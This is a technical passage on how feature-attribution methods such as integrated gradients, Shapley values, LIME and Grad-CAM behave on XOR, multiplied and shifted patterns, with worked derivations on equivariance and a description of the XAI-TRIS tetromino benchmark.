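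Janizek and colleagues observed the same cancellation in a neural network that represents XOR. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave identical maps for (0, 0), where nothing differs from the baseline, and for (1, 1), where two effects cancel. Their network's output was also flat around all four data points, so the second derivatives there were zero and the ordinary gradient was close to zero. The gradient of (−1, −1) is therefore specific to the formula above, and a fitted model with the same predictions may have a different gradient.

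The other class has a milder version of the problem. At (1, 0), integrated gradients from (0, 0) are (1, 0), because the second feature equals its baseline value and therefore scores zero. If the ground-truth mask contains both features, two of the four inputs get empty maps and the other two get maps that mark only one of the two features. Relevance mass accuracy would not detect this, since it is a perfect 1 for the map (1, 0) and undefined for an empty map.

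The recoding changed the result because it moved the baseline. In the 0/1 coding, the baseline (0, 0) is a data point of the same class as (1, 1). In the ±1 coding, the zero baseline is at the center of the four data points, which is (½, ½) in the 0/1 coding. From (½, ½), integrated gradients at (1, 1) are (−¼, −¼).

Shapley values with a random background give the same answer. Each absent feature takes the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is ½ with neither feature known, ½ with one known, and 0 with both known. Each feature changes the average by 0 when it is added first and by −½ when it is added second, so its score is their mean, −¼. The ±1 product equals 1 − 2f, so multiplying −¼ by −2 converts it to the earlier score of ½.

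Whether these methods fail on XOR therefore depends on the baseline. The empty map correctly describes the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the output is the same at both points. However, it does not show which features determined the class, and a random background or a midpoint is a better baseline for that.

A midpoint is not always safe either, since the training data contain no examples there. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

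ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1 = |x₁ + x₂| − 1.

The function agrees with x₁x₂ on all four ±1 inputs. At (0, 0), however, it outputs −1 instead of 0, the same value it gives ±1 inputs whose features differ. Shapley values from the zero baseline are now (1, 1) at the input (1, 1), but (0, 0) at (1, −1).

Integrated gradients are undefined at (1, −1) because the straight line from the baseline runs along the crease where the two halves of the function meet. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention the same problem for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The line to (1, −0.9) avoids the crease, and the scores there are (1, −0.9). Both are large in magnitude, although they sum to only 0.1.

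### What fails by construction

For a perfect model of the XOR problem, the activation pattern and FIRM are both (0, 0), whatever the baseline. The activation pattern is the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which here equals the class y = x₁x₂. The product x₁y equals x₁²x₂ = x₂, which averages to 0, so the covariance is zero. FIRM is zero because the average output is 0 for either value of x₁. These methods correctly gave no importance to suppressor variables in the linear problem, but they also give none to the XOR signals.

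PatternNet and PatternAttribution are a partial exception. They use covariances at each neuron, and a hidden neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ covaries with both features. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that these two methods did best on XOR images.

Selecting features one at a time fails for the same reason as the covariance. *Learning Non-Linear Feature Maps* (2013) hid an XOR pair among 100 features and found that greedy forward selection, which adds the most useful feature at each step, completely failed to identify the pair. It fails because no single feature is useful at the first step. The backward version, which starts with all features and removes them one by one, matched a randomised selection method in the same test. Backward selection resembles occlusion because the other feature is still present when one is removed.

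Testing features in pairs does not detect every interaction. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) defines the class as the sign of a product of three to five features, so any smaller subset of them is uninformative. Integrated gradients don't have this limitation when the model has learned the function. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature gets ⅓.

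The average signed gradient is also zero, because the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is +1 for half of the samples and −1 for the other half. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, correctly states that gradients cancel in expectation in the XOR problem. Katakam also claims that this defeats all first-order methods, meaning those that use only first derivatives, but that doesn't follow. The table lists the scores of x₁ for all four inputs in the ±1 coding, with a zero baseline for integrated gradients.

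| Score of x₁ | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Signed average | Average magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Integrated gradients of the predicted class's score | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

An irrelevant third feature would score 0 in every cell, so all of these methods separate the two signals from the noise on any single sample. Averaging magnitudes over the dataset preserves this separation, but averaging signed gradients destroys it. The signed scores in the last row don't cancel when the user explains the score of whichever class the model predicted (x₁x₂ for one class and −x₁x₂ for the other), because each feature then always contributes +½.

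Katakam's own dataset-wide map is the mean squared gradient,

(1/n) · Σₛ (∂f(x⁽ˢ⁾)/∂xⱼ)²,

where s runs over the n training samples. For XOR this is 1 for each signal and 0 for an irrelevant feature, so it doesn't cancel. The low scores that Katakam measured for XOR images need another explanation.

Experiments on small tables of numbers also contradict the general claim. *Learning to Explain* (2018) trained a network on ten independent, normally distributed features where the class probability depended only on x₁x₂, and ranked the features separately for each of 10,000 samples. DeepLIFT, SHAP and the paper's own method were best at ranking the two true features highest. Deng and colleagues derive the same exponent rule for the standard version of DeepLIFT as for integrated gradients, so a method of this kind can evidently find an XOR pair. The plain gradient did less well. One likely reason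 is that the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which can be close to zero when the inputs are continuous. The network's small accidental gradients for noise features may then be larger.

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, tested a harder setting. They trained a small network on 1,000 samples of XOR data and other non-linear problems, hiding the true features among a growing number of random ones, up to 2,048 features in total. For each method, they averaged the absolute scores over the samples and counted how many true features ranked at the top. They concluded that neural-network interpretation methods are far from reliable when a few interacting features are diluted among many irrelevant ones. Because they averaged absolute scores, cancelling signs can't explain this result. When there were more features than samples, the network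 may not have learned the rule cleanly, in which case a correct attribution map would include noise features.

### Multiplied patterns

A multiplied pattern also has zero covariance with the class, but for a different reason. Clark and colleagues generate each pixel as

xⱼ = (1 − αaⱼ) · ηⱼ,

where η is background noise with mean zero, aⱼ is 1 on the pattern and 0 elsewhere, and α sets the strength. (They also blur the edges of the pattern and rescale the images, which the derivation below leaves out.) One class has a T shape near the top left and the other has an L shape near the bottom right. The shape shrinks the noise towards zero, so the pixel's variance depends on the class while its mean is always zero. A linear classifier has nothing to work with.

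With white noise, where all pixels are independent, the best classifier follows from the normal distribution. Let v_T and v_L be a pixel's variances in the two classes. The log of the ratio between the probability of the pixel's value under class L and under class T is

½ · xⱼ² · (1/v_T − 1/v_L) + a constant.

Background pixels have the same variance in both classes, so their term is zero. Suppose that the noise has variance 1, that the shape multiplies it by s = 1 − α, and that both shapes cover the same number of pixels. The constants then cancel, and the sum over all pixels is

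f(x) = k · (Σ_T xⱼ² − Σ_L xⱼ²), with k = ½ · (1/s² − 1),

where the first sum runs over the T position and the second over the L position. Positive values favour class L, because large values at the T position suggest that the T is absent.

This weighted sum of squared pixels is non-linear but contains no interaction, since each pixel contributes separately. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients assign each pixel its own term: kxⱼ² at the T position, −kxⱼ² at the L position, and 0 in the background. For an ideal model, integrated gradients should therefore mark only pattern pixels and have a relevance mass accuracy of 1. Occlusion and Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same map, and input times gradient gives values twice as large.

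For a small example, let s = ½, so that k = 1.5, and take one pixel from each region:

- T position: 0.4
- L position: −1.2
- background: 2.0

The output is 1.5 · (0.16 − 1.44) = −1.92, which corresponds to a probability of 87 per cent for class T. The integrated gradients are (0.24, −2.16, 0). The background pixel has the largest input value, but its attribution is zero.

In this map, the pixel at the T position has a score of 0.24, which counts towards the L, even though the pixel is dim and dimness is evidence for the T. A zero baseline can't represent this evidence because a pixel value of 0 is the strongest possible sign of the shape. Shapley values with a random background correct the sign. They subtract the pixel's average squared value over the dataset, which is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625, and give (−0.70, −1.22, 0). Both pattern pixels now support the T, and the total is still −1.92.

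The zero baseline also makes the map brightest where the shape is missing. In an image with a T, the average squared pixel value is 0.25 at the T position and 1 at the L position, so the L position gets four times as much attribution. Clark and colleagues include both positions in the mask for this problem because they consider an absent shape as informative as a present one. If the mask contained only the shape in the image, the expected share of attribution inside it would be 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent, even though the map describes the ideal model correctly.

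For multiplied patterns, the ideal model's gradient is ±2kxⱼ at a pattern pixel and exactly zero at every background pixel. Katakam argues that this makes first-order methods unreliable because the gradient at a pattern pixel is proportional to random noise. The signed gradient does average to zero over the dataset, but the noise affects only how bright the pattern pixels are in the gradient map. The mean squared gradient is positive on the pattern and zero elsewhere, as in the XOR problem.

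The prediction depends on the noise being white. If neighbouring pixels are correlated, the log ratio also contains products of pattern pixels and background pixels, because the background helps estimate what the noise would have been without the shape. Integrated gradients assign half of each product to the background pixel. Background pixels therefore act as non-linear suppressor variables, and even an ideal model should have some attribution outside the mask.

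It also depends on the trained model being close to the ideal one. *Learning to Explain* has a similar small problem, where the class depends on the sum of the squares of four out of ten features. Every method it tested was near optimal, as expected from the algebra. On images, however, Katakam found that integrated gradients located a multiplied pattern no better than a random map did, so a network with good accuracy can compute a function that is far from the sum of squares.

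### Structure between the baseline and the input

Integrated gradients depend on the model's behaviour along the whole line from the baseline to the input, including regions unlike the input. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, examined this with functions of two features, whose scores can be drawn for every input. Completeness fixes the sum of the two scores, so they plotted the difference, m₁ − m₂, as a coloured map over the plane. They call this map an attribution field.

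They compared the gradient, SHAP and integrated gradients with their own method, Reveal-IG. Reveal-IG replaces the single point that moves from the baseline to the input with a cloud of random inputs, which starts out broad and gradually shrinks around the input. It attributes the change in the model's average output over the cloud, so completeness applies to this average and not to f(x) itself.

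On an XOR-like function, integrated gradients and Reveal-IG produced closely related fields. The formula x₁x₂ shows a possible reason. If the two features vary independently within the cloud, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so the width of the cloud has no effect. When both averages move from 0 to 1 together, each feature gets an attribution of ½, the same as with integrated gradients.

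SHAP's field for the simple XOR function had no structure, as the calculation with a random background implies. Neither feature changes the average by itself, so the two scores are always equal. Structure appeared when Murphy and Shrestha modified SHAP to reveal each feature in two or more steps, narrowing the range of possible values each time. On more complicated functions, SHAP's fields had patterns aligned with the axes, even for concentric rings, which look the same from every direction. This alignment weakened as the number of steps grew.

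The clearest problem with integrated gradients was an effect Murphy and Shrestha call shadows, in which a small structure near the baseline left long traces across the field and affected the scores of inputs far from it. To isolate the effect, they moved a bump in a circle around the origin and recorded the scores at the fixed point (1, 1). The bump was always far from that point, yet the integrated gradients changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. Reveal-IG had a weaker version of the same problem.

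A bump of height 1 shows how large a shadow can be. Let

f(x) = exp(−((x₁ − 0.571)² + (x₂ − 0.429)²)/(2 · 0.1²)).

The centre of the bump is slightly to one side of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and about seven widths from both ends. The output is practically 0 at the baseline, at the input, and at the two inputs with one feature present. The gradient at (1, 1), occlusion and Shapley values are therefore all practically zero. Integrated gradients are about (0.76, −0.76). These scores satisfy completeness, since they sum to 0, but they reflect a bump that has no influence on the model near the input.

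Murphy and Shrestha present these functions as diagnostics, not benchmarks, and chose them to illustrate weaknesses that their own method reduces. They also measured where integrated gradients accumulate along the line for 100 ImageNet photographs. Most of the attribution came from the early part, where the image was still far from the actual photograph. For the product x₁x₂, by contrast, three quarters of the attribution comes from the second half of the line, because the output at a fraction α of the way is α². Shadows are therefore a more serious concern for image classifiers than one would expect from the XOR formula.

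## Patterns that move or rotate, and what an attribution map should do

The XOR signals and the multiplied shapes occupy the same features in every sample. In photographs and recordings, the informative part can be almost anywhere, so a useful attribution map has to find it again each time. Two properties describe how models and maps behave when the input moves. A model is invariant under a transformation T if its prediction stays the same,

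f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x.

A map is equivariant if it moves with the input,

m(Tx) = T m(x).

If a model's diagnosis stays the same when a heart recording starts one step later, the scores for an abnormal beat should also move by one step.

The transformations in this section only reorder features. Examples are a shift in which values that leave one end return at the other, and a 90-degree rotation of a square image. A 45-degree rotation is not included because software has to interpolate new pixel values.

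### Why the gradient moves with the input

Let T be the matrix that reorders the features, so that its transpose Tᵀ undoes the reordering. If f(Tx) = f(x) for every x, both sides have the same derivatives with respect to x. By the chain rule,

Tᵀ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x),

and multiplying by T gives

∇f(Tx) = T∇f(x).

The gradient of an invariant model is therefore equivariant. Input times gradient is also equivariant, because T reorders both factors in the same way. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, prove a more general version that also covers transformations that change the input values. If a model ignores overall brightness, so that f(2x) = f(x), the gradient at 2x is half the gradient at x.

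Integrated gradients need a further condition because their formula contains the difference x − x′ between input and baseline. When T transforms the input, this difference becomes Tx − x′, which equals T(x − x′) only if Tx′ = x′, meaning that T leaves the baseline unchanged. If T can be a shift by any distance, only a constant baseline, such as all zeros, meets this condition.

For the earlier product x₁x₂, swapping the two features never changes the output. The swap also leaves the input (1, 1) unchanged, so an equivariant map must give both features the same score. But with the baseline (1, 0), which the swap does change, integrated gradients gives the scores (0, 1).

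The baseline can also move with the input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves that its variant of integrated gradients is equivariant under 90-degree rotations and reflections if the baseline is transformed the same way. Occlusion also needs an unchanged baseline. A random background, which helped with the XOR problem, meets this condition only on average, and only if shifted versions of each sample are equally likely, so a handful of samples will usually violate it.

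### A detector for a moving template

Consider a detector that slides the template (1, 2, 1) along a signal of ten points and outputs the best match:

f(x) = maxₚ (xₚ + 2xₚ₊₁ + xₚ₊₂).

The ends of the signal join up, so there are ten possible positions p. For the signal (0, 1, 0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the best match starts at point 4 and gives 2 + 2·3 + 1 = 9. The next best starts at point 3 and gives 7. A tiny change to the signal can't alter which position matches best, so the gradient is the template placed at points 4 to 6.

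Shifting the signal by one point leaves the output at 9. The table shows what happens to several maps.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0, 1, 0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
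| Occlusion, zero baseline | 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| LIME, fixed segments of two points | 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 5.5, 5.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 7, 7, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Gradient averaged over all ten shifts | 0.4 at every point | 0.4 at every point |

The first three maps move by exactly one point. Occlusion gives the middle point 5 instead of 6 because the detector uses a match of 4 at another position when that point is missing.

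The derivation assumes the gradient exists, but it doesn't when two positions tie for the maximum. Suppose the signal contains the same pattern twice, five points apart. Shifting the signal by five points changes nothing, so an equivariant map must treat both copies alike. Software that passes the gradient only to the first maximum will highlight only one copy.

In the derivation, T moves the whole input, including the background, but a benchmark generator usually places the pattern at a new position on fresh noise. The maps of two such samples therefore needn't be exact shifted copies of each other, even for a perfectly invariant model. With white noise, they are shifted copies on average, because shifting white noise doesn't change its distribution.

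### Methods that do not follow the pattern

A static map is the same for every input, so it can't follow a pattern that moves. Averaging the detector's gradient over all ten shifts gives 0.4 at every position, and averaging the squared gradient gives 0.6. Katakam's mean squared gradient is also a static map, and Katakam found that it overlapped with moving shapes in small images barely more than a random map did.

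Photographs can hide this weakness because their subject is usually in the middle. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) tested where maps have their highest point. On datasets with large, centred objects, using the same central blob for every image got nearly perfect scores. A generator that places patterns at random removes this shortcut.

Activation patterns blur for the same reason as other averages. Suppose half of the samples contain the template (1, 2, 1) plus noise, and a perfect classifier outputs 1 for these and 0 for the rest. If the template is always in the same place, the covariances of its three points with the output are (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). If its position is random, every point in the input has a covariance of 0.1 with the output.

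The result is worse when both classes contain a moving pattern. Clark and colleagues' T and L shapes cover the same number of pixels, so at random positions each pixel has almost the same mean in both classes, and the covariances are nearly zero. Aligning the samples first would restore the pattern, but this requires knowing the position the map is supposed to find. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use covariances at each neuron, can partly avoid the problem in convolutional layers, where a filter receives the same small patch wherever the pattern is. They can't avoid it in fully connected layers, and Clark and colleagues found that both methods did worse on moving shapes than on fixed ones.

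LIME produces a separate map for each input, but often scores groups of features instead of single ones. In the table, the segments are points 1–2, 3–4 and so on. Before the shift, the pattern has one point in the second segment and two in the third, and these segments score 2.5 and 5.5. Afterwards it has two points in the third segment and one in the fourth, and the scores are 7 and 1, although the model treats both signals identically. The share of attribution inside the pattern rises from 79 to 88 per cent. A shift by two points would move the scores by exactly one segment. If software derives the segments from the content of an image, they move with that content, at least approximately.

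Grad-CAM is limited by the size of the last feature map. If that map had five cells for the ten points, it couldn't exactly represent a shift of one point, which is half a cell. Katakam's network reduced 8×8 images to a 3×3 feature map, so each cell covered about seven pixels, while the shape covered only four. Some architectures, such as the vision transformer EfficientViT, have no suitable final map. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's highest point on EfficientViT fell on the object less often than a random point would.

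### Why real networks are only approximately invariant

A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so its output moves with the input. Other parts of a typical network break this symmetry.

The first is padding. An image's opposite edges do not join, so networks usually surround the image with zeros to let filters operate at the edges. If the ten-point detector used zero padding, shifting the signal by five points would split the pattern across the two ends and lower the best match from 9 to 8. Keeping the whole pattern inside the image prevents the split, but filters near the border still receive zeros instead of background, which gives the network information about absolute position.

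Pooling causes errors when it skips positions. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with the signal 0, 1, 2, 3, … . Taking the larger value of each successive pair gives 1, 3, … . If the signal starts one step later, at 1, the result is 2, 4, … , which is not a shifted copy of the first output. A shift by two would have kept the same pairs together.

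Fully connected layers have a separate weight for every position. Training on patterns at many positions makes these layers respond more similarly across positions, but does not guarantee identical responses. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, which removes the dependence on position at this stage. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added it to the image classifier VGG-16 and reduced the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining loss varied periodically with the size of the shift, as expected from the earlier pooling layers.

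Shifting an image can have a large effect on a model's predictions. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a small vision transformer kept its prediction for 83.7 per cent of ImageNet images after a random whole-pixel shift with wraparound. Its accuracy fell from 70.4 per cent on unshifted images to 50.9 per cent with the worst shift for each image. A redesigned version kept its prediction for 99.2 per cent of images and had a worst-case accuracy of 69.9 per cent.

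Even a tiny violation of invariance can have a large effect on the gradient. Suppose that

f(Tx) = f(x) + 0.01·sin(100x₁).

The extra term changes the output by at most 0.01, which no user would notice. But its slope is cos(100x₁), so it can change the gradient for x₁ by as much as 1, which is half the largest entry in the template detector's gradient.

### Measurements of equivariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured equivariance by transforming an input, computing its map, and comparing this with the transformed original map. Their score is the average cosine similarity over a group G of transformations,

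Equiv(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ_T cos(m(Tx), T m(x)),

where 1 means that the maps always match up to scale. The LIME maps in the table have a cosine similarity of 0.73 for the shift by one point.

The first tests used models that are invariant by design, so any score below 1 is due to the attribution method. One was a convolutional network for heartbeats of 187 time steps. It treated the two ends of each heartbeat as joined, had no pooling between layers, and used global average pooling after the last convolution. Other classifiers were invariant to shifts of clothing images, or to reordering the parts of molecules, 3D point clouds and film reviews. Each test used between 433 and 1,000 samples.

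Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points, and permutation importance consistently failed to be equivariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the methods' random baselines. In five clothing images they chose to illustrate this failure, the similarity between Gradient SHAP maps was only 0.06 to 0.21.

The second set of models was only approximately invariant. For image classifiers designed to tolerate rotations and reflections, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the equivariance of the gradient broke down. The sine example shows how this is possible. Convolutional networks with a fully connected layer in place of global average pooling had a similar problem, even after training on randomly shifted samples. (These networks also had pooling layers that skip positions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fully connected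 layer.)

Crabbé and van der Schaar report average scores for classifiers that they had trained on one image collection, STL-10, and tested on another, CINIC-10, under 90-degree rotations and reflections:

| Method | Equivariance score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.85 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.81 |

The group includes leaving the image unchanged, which always scores 1 for integrated gradients. Their average over the other seven transformations is about 0.85.

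A score of 0.87 is harder to interpret here, because it can't distinguish an error in the method from a small, real irregularity in the model. Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a faithful map to keep a high score when the model is nearly invariant, but if the model's gradient has changed, a gradient map that changes with it is accurate.

Later work illustrates both readings. Nishankar and colleagues, who propose a version of LRP for vision transformers, prove that its maps are equivariant if every layer's output moves with the input. They point out that Swin, a widely used transformer, doesn't satisfy this condition because it divides the image into windows fixed to the frame. When they shifted images by multiples of the window size, the rank correlation between corresponding maps was about 0.90 for their method and 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. Their method treats some of the network's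 internal factors as constants, which probably makes it less sensitive to small irregularities. This makes its maps more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate about the model's local behaviour.

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead treat an inconsistent map as a possible fault of the model, which may have switched to different evidence. They search for a small set of image regions that supports the prediction, flip these regions together with the image, and train the model to rely on the same regions after the flip. For a vision transformer, this raised the overlap between maps before and after a flip from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. Two earlier training methods, which only align gradient-based maps, left the overlap at 0.14 and 0.13.

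Averaging can make the maps of an existing model more consistent, but the details matter. Crabbé and van der Schaar show that averaging an explanation over all transformed inputs makes it invariant. This is the right goal for a list of influential training examples, which shouldn't change when the input moves. For an attribution map it is the wrong one, because it yields the uniform 0.4 of the template detector. Moving each map back to the original position before averaging gives

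(1/|G|) · Σ_T T⁻¹m(Tx),

which is equivariant. *DAVE* (2026) applies a related kind of averaging to vision transformers, using only small transformations, to suppress parts of the map that don't move with the image.

### Equivariant maps that are wrong

Equivariance compares a method's maps only with each other, so a method can be consistently wrong. If the template detector's gradient were always displaced by three points, it would still move exactly with the signal and have a perfect equivariance score, even though none of its attribution would fall on the pattern.

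The uniform map of 0.4 also scores perfectly, since shifting it changes nothing, but only 30 per cent of its attribution falls on the three-point pattern. Two of the baselines that ignore the model, the input itself and an edge filter, are also equivariant, apart from the filter's border effects. This matters in practice because Clark and colleagues found that an edge filter located moving shapes on smooth backgrounds better than nearly all attribution methods did.

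Suppressor variables can also produce a consistent error. Suppose neighbouring points share a background level that varies between samples. A detector with the template (−2, 1, 2, 1, −2) cancels this level because its weights sum to 0. If the pattern covers only the middle three points, half of the gradient's total magnitude falls outside the ground-truth mask. This half moves exactly with the pattern, so no equivariance test can detect the error.

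## The XAI-TRIS tetromino benchmark

In the hand calculations, correlated noise, XOR, multiplied patterns and moving patterns each cause trouble for a different group of methods. XAI-TRIS tests all four with the same image size, the same two shapes and the same attribution methods. Clark and colleagues released the first version in June 2023, and the journal Machine Learning published the final version in July 2024. Later work still uses the data. For example, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses it to test a method for removing credit from suppressor variables.

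The informative patterns are the T and L tetrominoes, two of the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. Both look different in each of their four 90-degree rotations, unlike the square and the straight bar.

### How the generator builds an image

Each dataset contains 40,000 greyscale images of 64×64 pixels, so the model has 4,096 input features. For each image, the generator takes these steps:

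1. Draw the class y, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Draw the shape or shapes for that class, with 1 on the shape and 0 elsewhere. A block is normally 8×8 pixels, so a shape covers 256 pixels.
3. Blur the shape with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 1.5 pixels) so that its edges blend into the background, and cut off everything below 5 per cent of the maximum.
4. In one of the four problems, move and rotate the shape at random.
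5. Draw a background and combine it with the shape.

Three of the problems add the shape to the background:

x = α · R(Ha) + (1 − α) · Gη.

The fourth multiplies them:

x = (1 − α · R(Ha)) · Gη.

Here a is the shape, H the blur, R the movement and η the noise. G either smooths the noise or leaves it unchanged. The signal weight α lies between 0 and 1.

Before adding shapes to backgrounds, the generator rescales both so that the squared pixel values of all shapes have the same total as those of all backgrounds. Shapes and backgrounds would therefore contribute equally at α = 0.5. Finally, the generator divides every image by the largest absolute pixel value in the dataset, which puts all values between −1 and 1 without changing the ratio of shape to background.

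The published description applies the same rescaling to the multiplied pattern. This would shrink the noise by only about 0.02 per cent, which no classifier could detect, so the code presumably scales that pattern differently. The α values for multiplied patterns are therefore not comparable with the others.

### The four problems

| Problem | Class 0 | Class 1 | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | T near the top left | L near the bottom right | added |
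| MULT | T near the top left | L near the bottom right | multiplied |
| RIGID | T at a random position and rotation | L at a random position and rotation | added |
| XOR | T and L both bright, or both dark | one bright, the other dark | added |

In XOR, every image contains both shapes at their fixed positions. The four sign combinations are

- class 0: a_T + a_L and −a_T − a_L,
- class 1: a_T − a_L and −a_T + a_L,

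and each makes up a quarter of the dataset. The signs of the two shapes play the role of x₁ and x₂ in the small XOR problem, so no pixel predicts the class by itself.

RIGID is named after rigid-body movement. Each shape is made of 4×4-pixel blocks and covers only 64 pixels, which leaves room for more positions. The whole shape always stays inside the image.

### Three backgrounds

Each problem comes with three backgrounds, making twelve datasets. The first background is white noise. For the second, called CORR, Clark and colleagues smooth white noise with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 10 pixels. The third consists of ImageNet photographs, cropped, converted to greyscale and shifted to an average of zero.

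The smoothing creates suppressor variables. Away from the image borders, two pixels of the smoothed noise at distance r have a correlation of

exp(−r²/(4 · 10²)),

which is 0.94 at a distance of five pixels. One such pixel therefore predicts 88 per cent of the variance of the other. If the first lies inside a shape and the second just outside it, the model can subtract the outer pixel to clean up the inner one, as in the two-feature example x₁ − x₂.

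The classifiers' accuracy suggests that they cancel the background when the noise is smoothed. On LIN with white noise and α = 0.03, they were right 88 to 90 per cent of the time, while the best possible classifier would be right about 92 per cent of the time. On smoothed noise they reached practically 100 per cent, although α was only 0.02. The best possible classifier for white noise at that α would be right only about 82 per cent of the time, so the higher accuracy on smoothed noise must come from cancelling the background.

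### What the mask contains

For RIGID and XOR, the ground-truth mask contains every pixel where the blurred shapes in that image are nonzero. For LIN and MULT, it contains the positions of both shapes, because an absent shape is as informative as a present one.

To solve LIN on white noise, a linear classifier adds up the brightness at one shape's position and subtracts the brightness at the other's, so it uses both positions in every image. If the mask contained only the visible shape, about half of the weights in a correct gradient map would count as false positives. In RIGID, no fixed position is empty in one class and filled in the other, so the mask contains only the visible shape.

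The XOR mask needs a different justification because the association property would require a score of zero for every XOR pixel. The journal version widens the requirement to include features associated with the target by construction. It also describes the XOR mask as equivalent to the earlier definition, under which a feature is important if it depends statistically on the target. The equivalence holds only if one considers pixels jointly.

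In LIN, MULT and XOR, but not in RIGID, every image has the same mask, so a static map could get a perfect score.

The masks also differ in size. They cover roughly a fifth of the image in the three fixed problems and 4 per cent in RIGID, including the margin of about two pixels that the blur adds around each shape.

### Three scores

All scores use the absolute values of the attribution map. Precision is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask. Importance mass accuracy, also called relevance mass accuracy, is the share of attribution inside the mask.

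The third score uses the earth mover's distance. Treat the map as a pile of sand and the mask as a hole of equal volume, spread evenly over the mask's pixels. The distance OT is the smallest possible total of sand times distance moved. The score is

1 − OT/δ,

where the total amount of sand is 1 and δ is the largest distance between two pixels in the image.

As an example, take a row of five pixels whose mask contains the first two. The largest distance is 4.

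| Map | Precision | Importance mass accuracy | Earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| 4, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.775 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.4 on average | 0.4 | 0.625 |

The first map misses the second pixel of the mask, which halves its precision but doesn't affect its importance mass accuracy. The second and third maps differ only in how far the false positives are from the mask, and only the earth mover's score changes between them.

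Clark and colleagues chose the last two scores to penalise omissions less. In a test on a single shape, a map that marked only part of the shape got a better earth mover's score than one that marked its outline. They concede that this score doesn't fully ignore omissions.

The earth mover's score can heavily penalize a map that omits one of two shapes. Random maps average 0.875 on the fixed problems, which corresponds to moving the importance an average of about 11 pixels. If a map marks one shape perfectly and ignores the other, half of its importance has to move to the other shape, so it scores below the random average if the shapes are more than 22 pixels apart. The T and L almost certainly are, since they are near opposite corners of a 64-pixel image. The same map has a perfect importance mass accuracy of 1.

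The earth mover's score also has a narrow range. Even on RIGID, random maps average 0.7, so a score such as 0.85 sounds better than it is. For future work, the authors suggest subtracting the random maps' average and dividing by their standard deviation. Random maps score lower on importance mass accuracy, at about the share of the image that the mask covers, which is roughly 0.2 on the fixed problems and 0.04 on RIGID.

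### Models, methods and minimum standards

The benchmark uses three classifiers. The first is linear and is used only for LIN, because it can't do better than chance on the other problems. The second is a fully connected network with four layers. The third is a convolutional network with four blocks of filters, each followed by pooling. The pooling moves one pixel at a time, so it skips no positions. This removes one of the usual reasons networks respond unequally to shifted images.

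XAI-TRIS trained each network for 500 passes through 90 per cent of the data, kept the version with the lowest error on a 5 per cent validation set, and tested it on the remaining 2,000 images. It trained five models for each combination of problem, background and architecture. The comparison includes only test images that every suitable classifier got right, so a wrong prediction can't have caused a bad map.

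The sixteen attribution methods include the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, LIME, permutation importance and several versions of SHAP. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but passes only non-negative values backwards through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map and works only for the convolutional network. All methods ran with the default settings of their software, and those that need a baseline input used an image of zeros.

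PatternNet, PatternAttribution and deep Taylor decomposition were available only in a different software library, so XAI-TRIS trained a second set of equivalent networks for them. The convolutional network in this set did not train reliably on XOR, so these three methods have no results for that combination.

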